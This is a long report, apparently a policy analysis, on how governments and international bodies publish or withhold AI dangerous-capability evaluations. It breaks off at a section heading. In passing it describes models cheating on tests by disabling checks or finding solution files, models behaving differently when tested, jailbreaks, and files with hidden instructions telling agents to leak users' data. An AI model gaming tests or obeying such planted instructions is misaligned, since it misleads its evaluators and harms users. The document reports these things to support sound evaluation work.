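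The group wanted the court to order the records released by 30 September. The two sides reached an agreement that month instead, and the group narrowed its request. On 30 October, the government refused to produce the key documents despite the agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through the refusal letter and the list of withheld records. The 30 records total 60 pages, and the government said it could not release even part of one.

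| Records | Pages | Date | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | National security, another law, internal deliberations |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | Internal deliberations |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | National security, another law, confidential business information |

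The earliest message to a company about trusted partners is dated 25 June, more than a month before the framework. So officials were clearing partners for early access while they were still writing the rules.

The government's national-security argument is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, because the national-security exemption covers only information that the government has properly classified. Officials may have classified some or all of the framework after the remark, or the remark may have been inaccurate. According to the letter, disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", but several private companies had already discussed the text with the White House.

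It is easier to see why the exemption for internal deliberations would cover the draft order, which includes discussions with government lawyers, than the framework, which was a finished document that companies had agreed to follow. But the exemption can also protect communications with the president, and the public list doesn't show exactly which argument the government meant to make for each page.

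The case for withholding the 28 messages looks stronger. The government said that the lists of trusted partners came from confidential customer lists. Another possible reason, which the government apparently didn't give, is that the messages could help outsiders estimate the classified threshold. They identify partners for a covered model, so they could show which models had reached the threshold.

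The "other law" in the table is a 2015 act that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats. It also supports GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the administration set up under a different section of the executive order. Protect Democracy had also asked for the clearinghouse's terms, but the government listed no such document.

The act was due to expire on 30 September. By the time of the lawsuit, the House had put a ten-year extension into its version of the annual defence bill, and the Senate had passed an extension until 11 December. These bills deal with protecting shared information and would not require the government to publish its AI tests. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the withheld records by 6 November.

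### A new name and a shorter line to the White House

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. The administration hired one in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had always regarded Fall's appointment as temporary and expected to name a new director within weeks. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over in the meantime and still held both jobs in November.

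By October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in keeping with Trump's preference for the term "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence". ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives its budget as $10 million a year. That is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

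The story also reports, citing two anonymous former government officials, that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This broadly matches an earlier report in The Information. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarised that report, the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI.

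The Associated Press found critics who feared political interference in the centre's findings, and others who thought closer ties to the president could bring it more money. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI, but said Trump had established a "Super Intelligence Force" and asked his science and technology advisers for a report on risks. In September Trump also asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but by early November the administration had not said how it would check whether they complied.

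If the reports are right, Cairncross helped stop the government's civilian testers from issuing public reports and now helps supervise them. His office also sent Protect Democracy the letter refusing to release the framework. In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy across the government. Clayton's main job is to oversee the intelligence agencies, including the NSA.

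## What do the international network and other governments publish?

The US testing centre mostly stopped publishing reports in June 2026, but a month later the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which the centre helped to found, published its first guide for AI testers. The Network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The Network has published a good deal about how to run a sound test, but very little about testing for the dangerous capabilities that worry governments most.

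### From "safety institutes" to "measurement"

The US Departments of Commerce and State launched the group in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the American institute as chair. NIST's *FACT SHEET* lists four priorities: safety research, best practices for testing, common approaches to tasks such as interpreting test results, and wider international participation. The members also agreed that risk assessments should be transparent and reproducible, among other things.

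The international network dropped "safety institutes" from its name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2025) attributed the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and stressed that public trust would help people adopt AI. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US centre took part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". Governments in the network could still agree on how to measure a model, despite these different aims.

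AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement that the Network published in February 2026. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and choose whether to measure a model's best or everyday performance. They should check their results for errors, report each evaluation separately, and write headline findings that a non-specialist can follow. They should also estimate uncertainty and consider other languages and cultures.

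Few testers would object to any of this, but members had not settled what information evaluators should share and with whom. They also had not settled whether every evaluation needs a *risk model*, a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. Without an agreed risk model, two governments can accept that an AI model answered 80% of a set of chemistry questions and still disagree about whether that is dangerous.

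### What the July guide asks of a tester

The Network finished its guide in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The guide is for outside testers who run existing tests that a computer can mark, often on a small budget. Much of the advice builds on the draft NIST published earlier that year.

Under the Network's guide, a tester first writes down the purpose of the test and defines the ability to be measured, such as answering graduate-level science questions. The tester then surveys the public benchmarks, reads some of their questions, and rejects any on which the best models all score too high to be told apart.

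The next step is *capability elicitation*, which means adjusting prompts and settings until the model shows what it can do. A badly worded prompt can make a strong model look weak, but a tester who tries many prompts and reports the best score will make the model look better than it is. The guide therefore recommends dividing the questions into three sets. With 200 questions, a tester might explore with 4, tune the prompts on 150, and keep the other 46 for the final score.

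The last set matters because the best of many prompts can score well by luck. Suppose a tester tries 20 equally good prompts on the same 46 questions, and the model's true success rate is 60%. If the 20 scores varied independently, the best would be about 73% by chance.

The tester also has to record whether the model's safeguards were on, run each question several times, and compare automated marking with human marking on a sample. A small trial run should come before the full one, and someone should read the transcripts afterwards because models sometimes cheat. They may look up the answers online, disable a check they are failing, or find a solution file somebody left in the test environment. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, and the guide acknowledges that the model may not mention this.

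Weapons and hacking hardly come up. The guide gives cyber misuse as one possible reason for a test and refers readers to AISI's research on how large a budget a model needs in cyber tasks, but it has no advice specific to biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber risks. It also excludes several kinds of test:

- agentic tests, in which a model uses tools over many steps;
- attempts to defeat a model's safeguards;
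- assessments that need a human expert;
- studies of how much a model helps people compared with, say, an internet search;
- tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

A tester who followed the guide closely could run a decent chemistry quiz, but would need other guidance to run an agentic test, such as AISI's Zero Energy test, or to measure how much models help people, as the laboratory trial with 153 participants did.

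The guide points readers to public advice on agentic tests and on studies with human participants, so secrecy doesn't explain most of these exclusions. The Network seems to have started with the easiest kind of test. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), members plan to work on agents next.

### Canada's answer on what to withhold

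Individual members addressed some of the open questions. On 8 July 2026, Canada's institute published a proposal on disclosure, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which starts from a presumption of openness. Under the proposal, evaluators should publish the evaluation's purpose and method, the exact version and settings of the model, the limits of the result, and any conflict of interest.

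They should also publish a confidence interval. If a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may be no better.

The institute would withhold datasets that contain dangerous information, methods for getting round a model's safeguards, and enough test questions to stop developers from training on them. Evaluators could still explain how they built and checked a secret dataset, and perhaps publish some invented examples. The institute would give the public enough to understand the result, while trusted bodies such as other governments could get more under controls. The model's developer might need the full details of a weakness to fix it. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, had proposed a similar way to sort the information that the British and American institutes share with the rest of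 the Network.

This is one member's proposal, and it leaves the hardest judgments to the evaluator. But it shows that a government can explain publicly why it keeps some information secret without revealing that information.

### Three joint tests

Between November 2024 and July 2025, the Network published three joint testing exercises. The members mainly wanted to find out whether institutes in different countries could run the same test and get the same answer.

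| Exercise | Models | What they tested | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, multilingual questions | 14, in one of the tests |
| Second, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Responses to five kinds of harmful request | 10 |
| Third, July 2025: fraud and data leaks | Two unnamed models as agents | Whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information | 9 |
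| Third, July 2025: hacking | Two unnamed open models | Public capture-the-flag challenges | Not a language test |

In the pilot, the three teams initially got different results, even on school maths. Singapore measured an accuracy of 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The teams exchanged code and logs and found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different software to read the answers. After Singapore corrected for this, its score rose to 96.2%.

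The reading test produced a larger gap, which did not come from an error. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives scores of 73.3 for Britain, 77.5 for Singapore and 82.7 for the United States. The Americans had spent longer on their prompts and had the model reason step by step. If a law had set a threshold of 80 on this test, the same model would have crossed it only in the American test.

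The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) credits Singapore, Japan and Britain with leading the second exercise. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts, and speakers of each language judged whether two models' answers were relevant and safe. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judges accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's, but doesn't reveal which model was which.

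Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English and did worst against *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to trick a model into ignoring its rules. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages. The testers also had an AI model mark the answers, and its marks differed from the human judges' on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Often the tested model had opened with a warning and then given the harmful information anyway, and the AI marker passed the answer because of the warning.

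Some prompts needed more than translation. Canada's team found that a prompt about infringing the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not work as a test, because the copyright had already expired in Canada.

The third exercise was the largest. In the first half, agents could use simulated tools, such as a program for sending money. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a hidden instruction in a file to send the user's private data to a stranger. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for one model and 23% for the other.

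Those figures don't measure safety alone. An agent could fail some of the innocent tasks because it couldn't operate the tools, so an incompetent model would look unsafe. The AI markers were unreliable here too. According to AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, they disagreed with human markers about 23% and 28% of the time on average. In one case, the human markers recognised a request to move money out of stolen accounts as criminal, but the AI markers classed it as harmless.

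Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests, and the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms the EU's part. They used two public sets of challenges, with 40 and 79 tasks, and varied one setting at a time. Doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens per attempt hardly helped. Removing one of the agents' tools also made little difference, since the agents usually found another way to run the same commands. Both models ran into faults in the test machines, such as missing files, on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may have been too low.

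AISI had warned that the finding about budgets might not hold for better models, and it later did not hold for Claude Mythos Preview, which made good use of far larger budgets.

The United States helped to run the pilot but does not appear as a participant in the reports on the second and third exercises. The hacking testers did, however, use its centre's version of one benchmark. None of the exercises tested whether a model could help someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. The exercises are good evidence that institutes can work together on public material, but they provide little evidence about whether the same institutes could compare secret tests.

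### What the standards bodies are writing

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish the Common Criteria, have not yet come close to producing an equivalent for AI. Their best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, dates from 2023 and lets a company get certified for how it manages AI, but not for the safety of a particular model. They have also been working on 42119, a series of documents about testing AI systems. The series includes work on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

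In December 2025 ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union held a summit in Seoul with more than 300 participants from 65 countries. ANSI's *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards* (2025) lists the four commitments they made there, which cover social aspects of technology, human rights, broad participation and helping countries build expertise, but not test methods.

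The European Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards to support the EU's AI Act. Their work covers risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, among other subjects, mainly for "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants. A company could use such standards to check whether its software treats applicants consistently, but not to find out whether a general-purpose model can help someone make a pathogen.

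### Britain: open about hacking, less so about biology

AISI publishes more about dangerous capabilities than any other government body in the Network. Its reports on Zero Energy and Kimi K3 name the models and give their scores. It also offers Inspect, the software it uses to run tests, for free. In October 2026 it issued technical guidance on gaps that appear when developers train and evaluate frontier models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*).

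The British institute has been more careful about publishing its work on biology. In autumn 2024 the British and American institutes each tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave the company findings before its release. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) notes that only the American results of the biological tests were published.

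So two close allies tested the same model for the same kind of risk and made opposite decisions about publishing. Their tests differed, and the British one may have contained more sensitive material, or the British may have been more cautious. The subject of a test alone does not determine whether a government will publish the score.

AISI said in early 2024 that it would keep the details of its methods confidential, so that nobody could game the tests, and publish a selection of results without sensitive or proprietary information. Developers see more, because they need to know how AISI got past a safeguard to fix it.

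Much less is known about what AISI shares with the security agencies. The NCSC helped review the design of Zero Energy, so it presumably knew more about the network than AISI later published. AISI can publish a great deal when it chooses to, but Britain has no public equivalent of the American order on which parts of a cyber test are classified, so outsiders have no rule to check AISI's omissions against.

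### The EU: full reports for the regulator, summaries for everyone else

The EU relies more on developers' own reports. In July 2025, the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code's safety chapter applies to the most advanced models and covers four main risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation of people.

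A company that signs the chapter writes two main documents. Its safety framework explains how the company will assess risks and what level of risk it will accept. A model report applies the framework to one model and sets out the test results, the safeguards and the company's reasons for considering the model safe enough to release. Both go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The company also reports serious incidents to the authorities.

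The public gets summaries, which companies promise to publish only when, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Companies may remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary of a model report should include a high-level description of the results and safeguards.

If a developer found that its model could help with six of the ten steps in making a toxin, the AI Office could read which six, how the developer tested them and how well the safeguards held. In the public summary, the developer might say only that it found some chemical risk and reduced it to an acceptable level.

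The Code requires evaluations to be reproducible and to show that their results are valid both inside the test and in the outside world, according to a footnote in the Network's guide. But each company defines its own tiers of risk. The EU has no common score at which a model counts as too dangerous, so the AI Office may receive two reports with quite different thresholds.

This arrangement keeps a lot from the public without classifying it. EU officials can read the full report under ordinary confidentiality rules, and the developer can still publish more.

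### China: published pass marks for content

China publishes numerical thresholds, but mostly for a different problem. In 2024, its national cybersecurity standards committee issued technical requirements for providers of public chatbots. A provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer.

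These tests cover 31 risks, including political content that the state forbids, discrimination and privacy violations. A model could pass them all and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. The same committee's broader AI safety framework discusses the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a risk to manage, but does not set a test with a pass mark for it.

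The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, is the more informative source on frontier risks. In July 2025 it published a risk framework, written with the consultancy Concordia AI, and a report on its own tests of Chinese and foreign models. The framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" to mark intolerable risk. The laboratory found that no model had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

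Those models are long out of date, but the laboratory published scores in areas where Britain had withheld its own. The laboratory is a research institute, and its report is not an official verdict. It is not publicly known whether the Chinese government also runs classified tests, or what any such tests have found.

### Who publishes what

| Publisher | Methods | Thresholds | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
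| The Network | Guide to automated tests; detailed reports on joint tests | None | Joint-test scores, mostly not linked to named models |
| Britain | Software and outlines of tests; details often withheld | No official pass mark; AISI has compared results with a company's own threshold | Cyber scores for named models; less on biology |
| United States | Draft guidance is public; the cyber benchmark is classified | Classified for cyber | Few since June 2026 |
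| European Union | Published duties for developers | Developers set their own | Public summaries; full reports go to the AI Office |
| China | Rules for testing content; a state-backed laboratory's methods | Official pass marks for content; the laboratory's own lines for frontier risks | The laboratory's scores; no known official results on frontier risks |
| ISO and IEC | General standards on managing and testing AI | None for dangerous capabilities | None, because they don't test models |

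Some of these gaps could be filled tomorrow by releasing a document. The NSA could publish the American cyber threshold. The AI Office holds model reports that are fuller than the public summaries, and AISI has unreleased biological results. These gaps come from secrecy or commercial confidentiality, which may or may not be justified.

The Network has no international threshold for biological risk to release, because its members have never agreed on one. Nor have they agreed on whether each evaluation needs a theory of harm. Lack of knowledge is also the main reason there is no ISO certificate for a safe model and no advice on how to interpret scores. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (FAR.AI, 2026) summarises a July meeting of nearly 200 researchers and officials. Speakers there described tests run with a fraction of the computing power that models use in practice, and benchmarks whose expert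 markers had less knowledge than the models they were marking. Declassifying a benchmark would not fix either problem.

But secrecy can prolong the scientific problems. Singapore's first maths score in the pilot was more than six percentage points too low, and the three institutes found out why by reading one another's code and logs. If an agency made the same mistake in a classified test, fewer people could spot it.

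## Which parts of a dangerous-capability evaluation need to be secret?

Most dangerous-capability evaluations contain some material that the evaluator shouldn't publish, but much less of it needs to be classified. The test items are the hardest part to justify publishing, especially in biology. There is a much stronger case for publishing the general method, the threshold and a summary of the result.

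Supporters of secrecy can argue that a fully published test would help attackers. The threat description would show which attacks a government expects and, by omission, which it doesn't. Attackers could use the questions and correct answers as a textbook. The method would show how to get the most out of a model, the threshold would show a developer how capable a model can be before anyone steps in, and the scores would rank the available models. Even if none of this is enough for an attack by itself, it might supply the one piece a competent group is missing. An evaluator who withholds too much can also publish it later, but can't recall a file that people have already copied.

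This is a good reason for caution, but it applies much more to some parts of an evaluation than to others.

### Threats drawn from intelligence

Evaluators testing for misuse need to know what real attackers can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test can rule out misuse only if the testers are better than real attackers at getting dangerous work out of a model. Testers can probably outdo amateurs, but they can't easily tell whether they match a foreign intelligence service, because its capabilities are classified. A university team might assume far too weak an attacker, and a reassuring result would then be little evidence that the model is safe.

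A detailed scenario can also expose its source. If a government intercepted emails between six people ordering equipment from a particular supplier, and then published a scenario with those details, the six might realise that someone was reading their email.

But readers can judge a test with much less detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), gives an invented example in which a small group wants to make one of the most dangerous pathogens on an official list. The group has about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree. Its main obstacle is specialised laboratory technique, so the evaluator tests whether the model can advise on it. Readers can tell from this description that the test doesn't cover a state laboratory, and publishing it reveals no intelligence.

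A government could publish the type of attacker in a threat scenario, their resources and the obstacle they face, and classify the evidence behind the scenario. Outsiders still couldn't tell whether officials had left out a more worrying scenario.

### Nuclear information and the law

An evaluator may have no choice about secrecy when the subject is nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) quotes the legal definition of Restricted Data, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Data can fall under this definition even if it did not come from the government or from research the government paid for.

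An official normally has to decide that information is secret, but the law treats Restricted Data as classified from the moment anyone creates it, according to Zhang and Henderson in *AI "Born Secret"?*. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work. In 1979 a court temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that a journalist had pieced together from interviews and public material. The government dropped the case later that year, after others had published similar information. Zhang and Henderson think a chatbot that explained how to build a bomb could break the same law, even if it had learned everything from public sources.

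This makes it hard to write a good test of nuclear weapons knowledge in public. The answer key would have to contain correct facts about weapons, and even marking answers could disclose a secret. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)*, people with access to Restricted Data must not confirm the technical accuracy of suspected secrets in the open literature. Suppose a chatbot gives two different values for some property of a bomb component. A weapons scientist could tell which is right, though most physicists couldn't, and would reveal the secret by publishing the mark.

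The rules for classifying nuclear information are less strict than the phrase "born secret" suggests. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* lists subjects that officials should generally presume to be unclassified, including basic science, civilian power reactors and general descriptions of how to produce nuclear material. Officials can't classify new information if there is significant doubt about the need to do so, and they can't use classification to hide mistakes or spare an agency embarrassment. Only the energy secretary or deputy secretary can classify information that a private person produced without a government contract, and the department must announce that it has made such a decision.

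This procedure is hard to reconcile with the idea that the information is secret automatically, but a developer would be unwise to rely on the more relaxed reading. Still, a sentence such as "the model gave novices no significant help" does not describe a weapon. Under the law, officials have a good reason to withhold nuclear questions and marked answers, but a much weaker one to withhold the overall finding.

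Zhang and Henderson doubt that controlling information will work for long if ordinary people can use models that reconstruct it. CSIS points out that a model can explain how to enrich uranium but can't supply the centrifuges. That is a reason to guard equipment and material more carefully, but not a good reason to publish the answer key, because knowledge may be the main thing that a state with reactors and engineers still lacks.

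### What the nuclear agency told Anthropic

The US government has found a way to give a private company useful results from secret tests of an AI model's nuclear knowledge. In April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's warheads, began trying to get Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to reveal dangerous nuclear information. It later did the same with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed the Claude 3 Sonnet test was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment.

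After a year of these tests, the NNSA and Anthropic began building a *classifier*, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and concerning ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) dates its announcement to 21 August 2025. According to Anthropic, the NNSA couldn't share classified information and the company didn't want to share its users' conversations, so the NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and generated hundreds of artificial conversations to test it. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had sorted them correctly, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process.

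The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning conversations, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all the conversations correctly. The misses, its only errors, were 5.2% of the concerning conversations and 3.8% of the whole test, so about 73% (3.8 ÷ 5.2) of the test conversations were concerning. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300, so only about 80 were harmless. With so few harmless conversations, the true false-alarm rate could be almost 4% even though the classifier flagged none of them.

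A low false-alarm rate matters because nearly all real conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless. If 10 out of 10,000 were concerning, the classifier would catch nine or ten of them, but a false-alarm rate of 1% would also flag about 100 harmless ones. When Anthropic tried the classifier on part of its real traffic, it flagged some harmless discussions of news from the Middle East. A second step, which looked at several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless.

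Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of AI companies, calls the project security theatre and argues that the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. The Phillips and Progressive cases suggest that this objection may not hold, since people have worked out sensitive designs from public material, and a model might too. But Anthropic's announcement gives no findings from the NNSA's year of testing, so the public knows how well the classifier sorted artificial conversations but very little about how dangerous Claude was without it.

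### Test items and public stand-ins

Biological and chemical test questions can be dangerous to publish even when no law makes them secret. To test whether a model can help someone modify a virus, an evaluator needs questions about modifying viruses and reliable answers to them. A reader could use those answers directly. If the answers got into a new model's training data, they would spoil the test and might teach the model something dangerous.

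The Canadian AI Safety Institute warns that withholding a few questions may not be enough, because a developer can use the published ones to generate many more like them. It recommends withholding a large share but says evaluators still disagree about how much. Evaluators can also use the hidden questions to check for inflated scores. If a model answers 90% of the published questions correctly but only 65% of equally difficult hidden ones, training has probably inflated its score on the published ones.

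Researchers have tried to avoid the problem by writing questions about safer, related knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, presents 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge. The developers removed sensitive and export-controlled information and made the rest available for anyone to download.

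Developers still use it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) uses the chemistry questions to assess Beam, a new model. The report warns that these questions don't measure whether a model can develop a chemical weapon, carry out a task with many steps, or help a dangerous user in conversation.

Public stand-in questions work best on weak models. If a model fails easy questions about ordinary laboratory work, it probably can't guide someone through something harder. If it answers nearly all of them, the evaluator learns only that a harder test is needed. By 2026 many models had reached this point. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the think tank RAND, found that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer gave useful information. Models' recent progress was concentrated in the difficult tasks that researchers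 think are most relevant to real risks. As models improve, evaluators will probably have to rely more on questions they can't publish.

But they can still publish the scores. On 28 October 2026 the company Scale AI released results from DualChem, its first benchmark under a research agreement with CAISSI, the US government's AI testing centre. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 600 chemistry questions that could come from an honest researcher or from someone with bad intentions. CAISSI and other government experts helped to define the subjects. Scale tested more than 30 models. On average they got about 50% of the questions right, and the best got about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% without a model and 48% with one. Models often recognised that a question could have a harmful use and then answered it anyway.

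Scale kept DualChem's test data out of circulation because models become too well adapted to tests that circulate widely, according to one of its executives quoted in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The government chose chemistry as the subject. DualChem's questions are about laboratory chemistry in general, so it isn't evidence that a novice could make a chemical weapon. But it shows that officials can help design a test on a sensitive subject without anyone classifying the scores, at a time when CAISSI itself had mostly stopped publishing reports on American models.

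### Methods that make a model stronger

A tester's tools can also help attackers. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. Other researchers later gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Their set-up would have helped a criminal far more than a list of scores.

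Publishing the better method also showed other testers that the first result, 5%, had badly underestimated the model. Had the method been secret, developers and governments might have gone on trusting that figure. Evaluators can usually publish the number of attempts, the budget, the kinds of tools and the marking rules. They have a good reason to withhold a trick for defeating a model's safeguards until the developer has fixed the weakness, and governments will want to classify techniques that their own hackers use. The Canadian institute advises evaluators to consider what readers could work out from the details they publish.

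### A known pass mark

If a threshold is public, developers can aim to score just below it. Suppose a government treats any model that scores at least 60% on a biology test as dangerous. A developer that wants to avoid delays could adjust its model until it scores 59%, and a hostile state could do the same with a model it wants to export.

If the developer lowers the score by removing dangerous knowledge from the model, the threshold has served its purpose, even though the developer was aiming for 59%. The problem is a model that keeps the knowledge but doesn't show it during the test. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which rigged emissions tests on its diesel cars. The emissions limits were public, and the cheating worked because the cars' software recognised laboratory tests and reduced emissions during them. Unexpected tests on ordinary roads exposed the cheating, which secret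 limits would not have done.

A developer can also get below a threshold by luck. If a model would answer 65% of all possible questions correctly, it has about a 12% chance of scoring below 60% on a random set of 100. If the developer submits ten slightly different versions and each gets a new set of questions, the chance that at least one falls below 60% is nearly three in four. An evaluator can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts or by counting all of them. Hiding the pass mark would help less, because the developer could keep submitting versions until one passed.

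Unlike a secret question, a secret threshold would also let officials change the pass mark after seeing the score, to spare one company or hold back another, without anyone outside knowing. To get full credit under McCaslin and colleagues' standard, developers must say which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores before the test. In one of the standard's examples, the threshold is 60%, the score of people with undergraduate science degrees. A model that scores lower is very unlikely to have expert laboratory skills, while a higher score is only weak evidence of danger and leads to more tests.

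The threshold may need protection if it is a description instead of a number. An attacker who reads "The model can complete every step except the fourth" learns which step to seek human help with. They could learn this from a score of 60% only if they already had the questions. The US government has nevertheless classified its threshold for cyber capabilities.

### Scores as a buyer's guide

If an evaluator publishes a ranking of models by their skill at hacking or virology, a criminal who would otherwise have tried five models can use it to go straight to the best one.

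A published ranking of models by dangerous capability does help attackers choose one, but only a little if anyone can use the models. An attacker can try several in an afternoon, and companies already advertise how good their models are at programming and science. Defenders often gain more from the ranking, since a hospital or a DNA supplier is unlikely to run its own tests. *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* reports that novices with AI models did better on tasks relevant to biosecurity than novices with only the internet. A health ministry might need a study like this to justify spending money on protection, while hardly any attacker needs one to think of asking a chatbot for help.

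Published scores also let outsiders check a common argument for releasing a new model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* rates its model's biological-weapons risk as "Limited" because the help the model adds is "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline", meaning the help people can already get from downloadable models. If those models' scores were secret, only officials and the developer could check that claim.

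There are better reasons to withhold some results for a time. Thieves could use an unreleased model's score to decide which company's computers to break into. A breakdown by step could show that a model is mediocre at most of virology but excellent at the one step an attacker can't do. Evaluators could wait until the model's release to publish the score, and then publish only the total.

### Reporting a test with parts missing

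McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from companies, governments and elsewhere on how to report chemical and biological tests without publishing dangerous details. Their standard has 28 criteria in six groups: how the test relates to a threat, how it was built and scored, how the testers tried to get the best out of the model, how the model performed, how that compares with a human or other baseline, and how the results were interpreted. A report gets one point for each criterion it meets, half a point for each it partly meets, and none for the rest.

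The standard calls for at least one sample question and answer, with dangerous parts blacked out if necessary. In the example, the pathogen's name and about 600 words of instructions are blacked out, but readers can still see that the question asked for genetic targets, a laboratory procedure, safety measures and a way to verify the result. They also learn that the question was harder than about half of the others.

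Under McCaslin and colleagues' approach, a developer that leaves out sensitive details can still get full credit by giving them to an independent body, such as AISI, which then adds a statement to the report. This is better than the Canadian guidance, which doesn't require anyone else to check what the evaluator leaves out, but it depends on the independent body having the time and expertise to check the details before signing the statement.

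The standard measures only whether a report gives readers enough information to judge how good the test was, so a report that describes a bad test can still get a perfect score. The standard's first version covers only sets of questions and tasks, not experiments that compare people working with and without a model.

### A virus test and a network test

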